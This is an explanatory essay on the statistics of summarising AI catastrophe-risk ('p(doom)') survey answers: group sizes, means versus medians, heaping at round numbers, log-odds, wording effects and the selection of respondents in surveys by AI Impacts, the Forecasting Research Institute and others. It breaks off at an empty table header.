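# Summarising individual estimates of the probability of catastrophe when respondent groups differ in size

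## What is being summarised, and for what purpose

Surveys of AI researchers, forecasters and the public ask how likely it is that artificial intelligence will cause a human catastrophe. Informed people disagree widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People who publish these surveys reduce thousands of answers to one or two figures, usually a mean or a median (the middle answer when all are put in order).

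A respondent group is a set of people whom a survey recruits or classifies together, such as authors at AI conferences or superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments on questions whose answers became known). Groups differ in their typical answer and often greatly in size, so a pooled figure can rise or fall because one group supplied more people, even if nobody changed their mind.

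An individual answer is usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Definitions vary, but it broadly means a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when the release of GPT-4 and warnings from prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton brought it into newspapers. It returned to the headlines in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

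An individual's estimate of the probability of catastrophe expresses a degree of belief and is not based on a count of past cases. Someone who says 10% regards the catastrophe as about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Axios reports that Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. At a session with the evaluation organisation METR in June 2024, he gave 10–20% as his all-things-considered view, which allows for what others think, and put his independent impression above 50%. The difference matters when combining answers, because all-things-considered estimates already include other people's opinions, and a respondent asked only for a probability may give either kind.

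### Outcome, time limit and conditions

The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its broadest question, which is how probable it is that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. One variant covers only catastrophes that follow from a human inability to control advanced AI, and another adds a limit of one hundred years. In 2023 AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and 1,321 people answered the broad one, 661 the one about control and 655 the one with the time limit.

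Superforecasters and subject experts made and debated forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The tournament defined both catastrophe and extinction by numbers of people. Ezra Karger, its lead author, explained on episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the organisers asked separately about extinction and "catastrophic risk", the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that a fall in world population below 5,000 counted as extinction. Participants gave forecasts for several dates, the last of which was 2100.

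If machines took permanent control of a world in which eight billion people went on living, that would count as a yes on AI Impacts' broad question and a no on both of the tournament's. The definition of the outcome affects the answers considerably. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published by the tournament's organisers, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% probability of catastrophe and a 1% probability of extinction, from all causes, by 2100.

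Scholars have not settled the vocabulary either. The review *Extinction of the human species* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers anything that threatens premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, including irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers a simpler definition, extinction alone, and rejects it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and still allow recovery. The tournament used a similar threshold but required those people to die.

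For some of these questions, one probability must be at least as high as another. Extinction counts as "extinction or disempowerment", so a consistent respondent cannot give extinction the higher probability. Likewise, the risk within a century cannot exceed the risk over all time. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, uses this reasoning in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to argue that a median of 5% for the next hundred years implies at least 5% with no time limit. Other pairs, such as extinction by 2100 and a million deaths by 2030, have no fixed order because each can happen without the other.

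*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest definition of catastrophe among the recent expert surveys. It covers, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms, all by late 2030. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts were asked about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The mean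 estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

A cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody counts as a catastrophe in these data, so a headline saying that experts see a one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe would be defensible but would have very little to do with p(doom). Saeri and colleagues note that their figures are hard to compare with the tournament's, where a catastrophe meant some 800 million deaths and the estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. They also warn against combining the 24 percentages into a chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because they didn't ask respondents for that probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

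Their study also shows how much the assumed conditions matter. When they asked the same respondents about the same outcome and deadline, but told them to suppose that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against the risks, the mean for dangerous capabilities dropped from 21.5% to about 12%.

Individual statements differ in all of these ways at once. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three researchers' figures. Hubinger put extinction within a decade at "greater than 10%". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put extinction at about 50% and gave no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The mean of 10, 50 and 70 is 43%, but this does not estimate the probability of any one event.

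Converting figures to a common deadline requires an opinion about how the risk is spread over time, which the respondent has not stated. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over the ten years from 2026 would grow to 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%, by 2100. But there is no reason to expect a constant annual risk. If a respondent thinks that most of the danger falls in the few years when AI systems first surpass people, the two figures would be nearly equal. Deadlines also change when estimates are reported: the summary above the Los Angeles Times article places the estimated risk in "this decade", but Hubinger had spoken of the next ten years.

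### Odds and log-odds

Many of the probabilities at issue are small, and on an ordinary percentage scale small probabilities crowd together near zero. Odds and log-odds spread them out. The odds of an event compare the chance that it happens with the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

odds = p / (1 − p)

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of −4.60. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20, and a probability of 50% to even odds and log-odds of zero. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x).

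An increase from 1% to 10% is 9 percentage points, while an increase from 10% to 50% is 40. In log-odds the two increases are nearly equal, at 2.40 and 2.20. Estimates of 0.1% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, but by 2.31 in log-odds. On the log-odds scale, two sceptics who both seem to think there is almost no chance of catastrophe may therefore disagree about as much as a sceptic at 1% and a worried colleague at 10%.

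Besides being convenient, the log-odds scale shows the same evidence as the same size of shift, whatever probability a person starts from. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not multiplies anyone's odds by ten. It would move one person from 1% to about 9% and another from 10% to about 53%. Although these changes differ greatly in percentage points, each adds 2.30 to the person's log-odds.

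### Describing opinion and estimating risk

People want a summary figure for two easily confused purposes: to learn what a group of people believes, and to get the best available estimate of the risk itself. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace defends her surveys on both grounds. She writes that the surveys refute the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That is a point about researchers, and it holds even if they are wrong about AI. She then argues that policy decisions rest on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. Here the answers serve as evidence about the risk itself, though Grace thinks they are rough and not highly reliable.

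If the purpose is to describe the opinion of a target population, the correct figure is the one that would result if everyone in that population answered the survey. Headcount weighting gives each respondent equal influence, so a group's weight is its share of all respondents. This comes close to the correct figure when the sample resembles the population.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. The 900 who build AI systems all put p(doom) at 1%, and the 100 who study the dangers of AI all put it at 10%. The mean in the field is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. Now suppose 60 of the builders and 40 of the danger specialists return a questionnaire. The mean of the replies, counting each equally, is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. This is more than double the field's mean, even though every reply is honest, because the danger specialists are 10% of the field but 40% of the respondents.

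The target population of a survey is often narrower than the phrase "AI experts" suggests. For its latest survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 replies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The researchers believe that staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies publish less and less there. A headcount summary of the replies can describe the people who publish in these venues, provided that those who answered resemble those who did not, but it cannot describe the industry.

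*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023. The audience's median before the event was in the 40–60% band, while the researchers' was 5%. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Each median may describe its own group fairly, but pooling the answers by headcount would give a figure that describes no population anyone is interested in.

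Some researchers would use surveys only to describe what respondents think. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to surveys that treat respondents as having privileged access to the future. They asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. Because the question was about worries rather than probabilities, this result is compatible with a median p(doom) of 5% or 10%. A researcher can give such an estimate and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

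Using the answers to estimate the risk requires an argument about who knows what, which no sampling method can provide. A perfectly representative sample of people with no insight into the risk accurately shows only what those people guess. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are well placed to answer because they know the technology and its past dynamics, but note that these researchers may lack general forecasting skill. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that specialists may be less well calibrated (events that a calibrated forecaster rates at 10% happen about one time in ten), and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

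The number of respondents in each group does not settle how much weight the group should get. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters and 15 general experts on existential risk in the 2022 tournament, so weighting by headcount gives the superforecasters almost six times the influence. That ratio reflects recruitment and is not evidence of forecasting skill. Weighting by headcount is defensible if all respondents make independent errors of the same typical size, because each answer then carries the same amount of information. But people who read the same papers and argue with the same colleagues tend to make similar errors, so the fortieth such respondent adds much less information than the first.

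Ordinarily, forecasters' track records would decide whose estimates deserve more weight. In the *Financial Times* in September 2026, the columnist Tim Harford describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert prophecy, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford remarks that waiting is not a satisfactory tactic when the forecast is the death of all humans. Tetlock is now involved in an outlook on AI risks in which AI forecasters predict losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. Forecasts of the smaller losses can be checked, and they may be some guide to the larger ones. How good a guide is again a matter of judgement, and people who disagree about p(doom) will probably disagree about that too.

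Between the smallest and the largest group in the main surveys lies a factor of 284.

| Survey | Year of survey | Respondent group | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Authors at two AI conferences | 738 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Authors in six AI venues | 2,778 |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | Authors in six AI venues | 1,580 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters | 88 |
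| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Experts on AI, nuclear and biological risk | 59 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | General experts on existential risk | 15 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 |
| Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues | 2025 | Specialists in AI risk | 272 |

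## Medians, means and percentiles within one group

In the imaginary field of AI researchers, 60 builders and 40 danger specialists returned the questionnaire. Each builder put p(doom) at 1% and each specialist put it at 10%, so the mean is 4.6% and the median is 1%. If 11 more specialists had replied in place of 11 builders, the mean would have risen by only one point, to 5.6%, but the median would have risen to 10%. A reader who saw only the median would think that opinion had changed tenfold.

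Four summaries recur in reports of these surveys. For n answers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in ascending order:

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

median = the middle answer, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if n is even

k-th percentile = the smallest answer that at least k% of the answers do not exceed

share at or above t = (number of answers that are t or higher) / n

The median is the 50th percentile. It depends only on how many answers lie on each side of it, so a respondent who changes their answer from 20% to 90% does not change a median of 5%. The mean also depends on how large each answer is, and in a survey of 100 people the same change raises it by 0.7 percentage points. The median is the value m that minimises the sum of the distances |xᵢ − m|, while the mean minimises the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − m)². Squaring gives outlying answers more influence on the mean.

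### The long tail of high answers

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the raw answers of the 1,321 researchers who received AI Impacts' broad question in 2023. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% (the 5th percentile) to 70% (the 95th). The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points.

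Such a distribution is right-skewed, with most answers near the low end and a long tail towards the high end. The floor at zero helps to produce this shape. If the median is 5%, an answer can be at most five points below it but up to 95 points above it. The median depends only on how many answers lie on each side of it, while the mean also depends on how far away they are. An answer of 70% is 65 points above the median, so it would take thirteen answers of zero to balance it, and high answers like this pull the mean above the median.

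The top 5% of respondents each gave an estimate of at least 70%, so they contribute at least 3.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points, more than a fifth. If they had all said 5% instead, the mean would have been below 13% and the median would still have been 5%.

The December 2024 survey, published in September 2026, has a similar tail. For the broad question, Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across all three wordings, with 1,489 respondents, it reports a mean of 18.2%, with 51% of respondents at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. These shares allow a rough estimate of how much the highest answers contribute to the mean. If the 49% of respondents below 10% averaged 2.5%, and the 25% between 10% and 25% averaged 13%, these two groups would together contribute about 4.5 points. The top 26% of researchers would then have to average about 53% to supply the other 13.7 points,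 which is about three quarters of the mean.

Neither the mean nor the median describes a typical researcher very well. Probably few people gave an estimate near the mean, and the median doesn't show that a sizeable minority thinks the odds of catastrophe are close to even.

News reports sometimes confuse the median with the mean. IFLScience wrote of the 2023 survey that "the mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent", but 5% was the median. The mean on the broad wording was more than three times as high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines at the time all said, in one form or another, that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Even where the median is right, this describes the researchers loosely, since Grace and colleagues found that 47% of those who answered the broad question gave at least 10%. It also leaves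 out disempowerment, which the question included.

Right skew depends on where a group's answers lie, and other groups answering much the same question do not show it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% for the Harvard audience, whose median was in the 40–60% band. Opinion there centred on the middle of the scale, with room on both sides. Kauk put the question, word for word, to 241 large language models and found a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, with the middle 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. He doubts that these are independent judgements, since the models probably echo published expert polls, among other things. The models' median matches the one Portfolio reports for researchers in 2024, yet the researchers' answers in 2023 varied five times as much as the models' did. A median of 10% can therefore occur in a group that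 nearly agrees or one that is deeply divided, and readers need the percentiles around it to tell which.

### Round numbers and the move from 5% to 10%

People usually estimate the chance of human extinction in round numbers, so their answers cluster at values such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. A calculation by AI Impacts shows the cluster at 5%. To test whether dropouts could have distorted the 2023 results, AI Impacts supposed that the least worried respondents had left the survey or skipped questions. The true medians would then lie at what look like the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers. Both percentiles are 5%, the same as the recorded median.

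One question, put to all respondents, asked them to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents in 2023 gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. So 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them presumably answered exactly 5%. With a cluster that large in the middle of the distribution, opinion can shift a good deal before the median moves.

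Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to the extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016, so the median alone would not have shown the change.

| Year | Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome, supposing high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
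| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, supposing high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, broad wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, broad wording | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
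| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, three wordings together | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

The opposite happens when the middle of the distribution lies near the edge of a heap. On the broad wording in 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, just short of the half needed to bring the median to 10%. If a little over three in every hundred respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, but the mean would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

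In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% on the broad wording and 10% on the wording about loss of control. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. But different people answered the two versions, and their answers were fairly similar despite the very different medians. The share who gave a probability of 10% or more was 47% on the broad wording and 51% on the other. Random assignment alone would produce a gap of four points or more, in either direction, roughly one time in ten.

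The same caution applies to the rise in the broad question's median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, although something probably did change. Weighting the three 2023 shares by their numbers of respondents gives 46.5% who answered 10% or more, compared with the 51% that Portfolio reports for 2024. If opinion had stayed the same and both samples were random draws from the same population, a gap that large would occur about one time in a hundred. A change in who chose to reply could also have caused the gap. The mean for the broad question also rose, but only by 2.1 percentage points, or about an eighth of its earlier value.

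Interpolation gives a rough idea of how much of the jump comes from heaping. It treats the answers as if people had spread them evenly between one round number and the next, instead of stacking them on the lower one. If S₅ and S₁₀ are the percentages of respondents at or above 5% and 10%, and the middle respondent lies between those values, then

interpolated median = 5 + 5 × (S₅ − 50) / (S₅ − S₁₀)

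For the three wordings of 2023 together, S₁₀ is 46.5. We can borrow a value for S₅ from the question about extremely bad outcomes, where it was 58. The interpolated median is then 5 + 5 × 8 / 11.5, or about 8.5%. For 2024 the middle respondent lies between 10% and 25%, and the same method gives 10 + 15 × (51 − 50) / (51 − 26), or 10.6%. The interpolated median therefore rises by about two points, much as the mean does. The 2023 figure is uncertain because it depends on the borrowed value. If S₅ was really 55 or 65, the 2023 figure becomes 7.9% or 9.1%, and the rise is 2.7 or 1.5 points. By this estimate, heaping accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the five-point jump.

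The median estimate of the risk has doubled, but saying that "researchers' estimate of the risk has doubled" gives a misleading picture of the researchers. The surveys also don't show a steady rise, since the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell sharply in 2023. Although the 2024 answers were not published until September 2026, they predate all AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

Small differences in phrasing also matter when answers heap on round numbers. Grace and colleagues describe the shares of 41% to 51% in one place as respondents who gave "at least" a 10% chance and in another as those who gave a "greater than 10%" chance. The second description excludes everyone who answered exactly 10%, which is probably a lot of people. Only "at least" fits the other results. If 51% of respondents had answered above 10% on the loss-of-control wording, the median for that wording would have been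 above 10%, but no median in the survey was.

In small groups, chance can move a median a long way even when answers don't heap on particular values. Grace and colleagues quote the forecasting tournament's median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, which was 3% among its AI experts. The 95% interval around that median ran from 0.49% to 10%. It was calculated by bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the collected answers, recomputes the median for each and measures how much the medians vary. The top of the interval is about twenty times the bottom, so the median is of little use for fine comparisons with other groups.

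### Medians do not add

Suppose that three people each estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI and the probability of one caused by anything else, and that at most one of these catastrophes can happen.

| | AI | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Second person | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Third person | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Mean | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7.3% |

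The medians for the two causes sum to 2%, but the median total is 10%. Two of the three people think a catastrophe fairly likely but disagree about the cause. The second person's low estimate is the median for each cause because it falls between the other two, but that person's total is the lowest of the three. The means for the two causes do sum to the mean total, apart from rounding, because the order in which one sums causes and people doesn't affect the result.

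Subtracting medians also gives the wrong answer. The group's median estimate of the risk from AI is 1%, and the mean is less than 4%, but subtracting the median for other causes (1%) from the median total (10%) gives 9%.

A 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers by Zhang and colleagues, quoted by Grace and colleagues, shows a large gap of this sort. The median probabilities for the five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence were 20% for extremely good, 27% for good on balance, 16% for more or less neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 2% for extremely bad. The five outcomes cover every possibility, yet the medians sum to 75%. This can happen even if each respondent's answers sum to 100%, because many people gave one outcome or another a high probability and the medians don't reflect those high answers. Scaling the five medians up to sum to 100% would turn the 2% into 2.7%, but that number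 would be neither the median nor the mean of the researchers' answers.

Multiplying conditional estimates creates a related problem, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose that three people put the chance that high-level machine intelligence is ever built at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of catastrophe if it is built at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, and their product is 25%, but the three people's overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Using means does not help, since both means are also 50% but the mean of the overall estimates is 14.3%. The mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means, but the same holds for products only if the two sets of answers are uncorrelated. The survey question about extremely bad outcomes is conditional on the machines existing, so multiplying its median by the median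 chance that somebody builds them does not reliably give the median overall estimate. Analysts have to multiply each respondent's two answers first and then summarise the results.

### Wording and answer format

Grace and colleagues varied the wording of their questions because earlier research had shown that framing can greatly influence answers. The three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment still produced fairly similar results, with between 41% and 51% of respondents giving a probability of 10% or more. The version with a limit of one hundred years had the lowest share, as expected, because it excludes later outcomes.

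The format of the answer made more difference. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, against 16.2% on the broad wording, which asked for a single probability. The five-outcome question also had respondents suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, which should, if anything, raise the figure, at least among people who doubt that anyone will build it. A plausible explanation for the lower mean is that respondents saw four other outcomes to which they could assign probability. Some may also have counted permanent disempowerment as merely "bad on balance". Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the two questions as close, which fits the medians, both 5%, much better than the means.

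Answers about dates depended even more on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a fixed probability, such as 50%, of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by a fixed year. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, and they combined the two with equal weight. The headline date of 2047 is therefore an average across both question formats as well as across respondents.

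Critics, including Scientific American in a headline, have accused the survey of inflating the risk, and AI Impacts has replied to several versions of the complaint. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question with the hundred-year limit because the organisers had randomly assigned the rest to one of two sister questions, not because the rest declined to answer, as some readers inferred. Nearly all participants answered two questions about extinction-level outcomes, drawn from four wordings, and the median for each wording was 5% or 10%. Some also suspected that unworried respondents had dropped out because they disapproved of a questionnaire focused on existential risk, leaving a more worried sample. AI Impacts replies that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality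 before extinction was mentioned even as an example. It also tested the questions beforehand on people who explained aloud how they understood them.

Random assignment provides good evidence against the claim that one peculiar phrase produced the result. The groups that received different versions differ only by chance, so a phrase with a strong effect would have produced a gap between their answers. But random assignment cannot detect the effect of something that all the versions share. All four mention human extinction and ask for an answer on the ordinary probability scale, where 1% looks very small.

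Some evidence suggests that the response scale can greatly affect estimates, at least among the general public. In what Grace and colleagues call an extreme example, the organisers of the forecasting tournament also surveyed college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. The far lower answers came from people who had seen example odds for rare events. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between 5% and one chance in 20 million. Someone who types "1%" may mean only that the event is very unlikely, and may choose a completely different number after seeing example odds. The examples may also have lowered the answers by suggesting what sort of number was expected, so the lower figures are not necessarily the sincere ones.

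Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might apply to AI researchers, but think their technical knowledge and training with numbers may protect them. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes. If this effect were at work, their estimates should have been lower. The second point is weaker than it looks, because people already worried about AI have more reason to think about it.

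If researchers use small percentages loosely, this affects the median far more than the mean. On the broad wording in 2023, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. If all of them meant a chance of practically zero, the median would fall from 5% to practically zero. The mean would fall by at most 5.3 points, to no less than 10.9%, because each of those respondents gave an answer below 10%. The median depends entirely on what the people in the middle meant by "5%", although it is usually the cautious choice for skewed answers because a few extreme respondents cannot raise it much. Most of the mean comes from people who gave probabilities of 10% or more, which are harder to explain as a way of saying "almost never".

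## How the choice of respondents shapes a group's typical answer

Groups that answer the same question at the same time can have very different medians. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Both groups had the same definition of extinction and background documents, so wording cannot explain the eightfold difference.

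### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It looked for experts at organisations that work on existential risk, in university departments and in company laboratories, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts classified the applicants using their publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. The 80 experts they chose included 32 on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. The other 15 were "general" experts, who study long-run risks to humanity.

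The participants worked through four stages over several months, making forecasts, explaining them in writing and debating them in teams. Experts and superforecasters met only in the later stages. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. Despite these incentives, neither group materially changed the other's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

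The organisers asked for the probability of extinction caused by AI by three dates, and they also surveyed members of the public. The medians were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| General public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. From the 2030 deadline to the 2100 one, the gap grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points but shrinks from 5.3 to 2.1 in log-odds. A writer can therefore make the groups seem to nearly agree by quoting the 2030 gap in percentage points, or to disagree widely by quoting it as a ratio.

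The public's median estimates for 2050 and 2100 are close to the AI experts'. This agreement only weakly supports the experts' estimates, because the public's answers depend heavily on the response format.

Answers varied far more within each group than the medians did between groups. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding zeros. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates spread fairly evenly between 0.1% and near certainty, and two gave much lower ones. The 15 general experts agreed most closely, but even their estimates differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. For superforecasters and domain experts combined, again excluding zeros, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of nearly 400,000. The medians are therefore informative about the groups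 but a poor guide to what any one member thinks.

Part of the gap between the medians reflected disagreement about AI progress. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070. Many doubted that it would. One participant guessed that about half of the two sides' disagreement was about how powerful AI would become this century. A superforecaster and an AI expert could therefore agree fairly closely about how dangerous such AI would be and still give very different answers for 2100.

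### Groups chosen by opinion or interest

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to work out why, a format known as adversarial collaboration. It sorted them by opinion into 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics". By the end, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The definition covered extinction and a collapse in which the world economy or population stayed tiny for at least a million years.

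The ratio of these medians is 167, compared with 8 in the tournament. The larger ratio does not necessarily mean that disagreement between experts and superforecasters had grown, because the organisers chose participants because they disagreed. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 20% figure does not represent the view of AI experts in general, since experts with low estimates could not have entered the concerned group.

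The Summit on Existential Security gathers leaders in AI safety and related fields. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25%, the mean was 34.1%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. These figures are not strictly p(doom), because the question did not name AI as the cause, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from scenarios such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

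The Harvard audience, whose mean was 50.5% before the event, had come to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is an author of the survey and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. About 180 people attended, and the results cover the 89 who completed the questionnaire both before and after. Unlike the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, they were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers somewhat.

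Another question on the same form shows more clearly how unusual the audience was. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93% of respondents already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. The surveys were two years apart and few of the audience were undergraduates, but a gap of over 50 percentage points at the same university suggests that the audience was strongly self-selected by opinion.

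The Forecasting Research Institute has also set up a larger and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of top AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Respondents disagree widely here too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in expert forecasts, across all questions, to differences between experts, and the other half to the uncertainty each expert expresses about their own forecast.

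In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median for 2100 as 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The published summary gives no unconditional figure. Calculating one would also require each expert to estimate how likely the scenarios are, including any between slow and rapid.

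The panel's 10% for rapid progress and the AI Impacts median of 10% for 2024 are answers to different questions. The panel's outcome requires mass deaths, which AI Impacts' does not. The panel also had to assume a particular rate of progress, while the AI researchers did not.

| Group and year | Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
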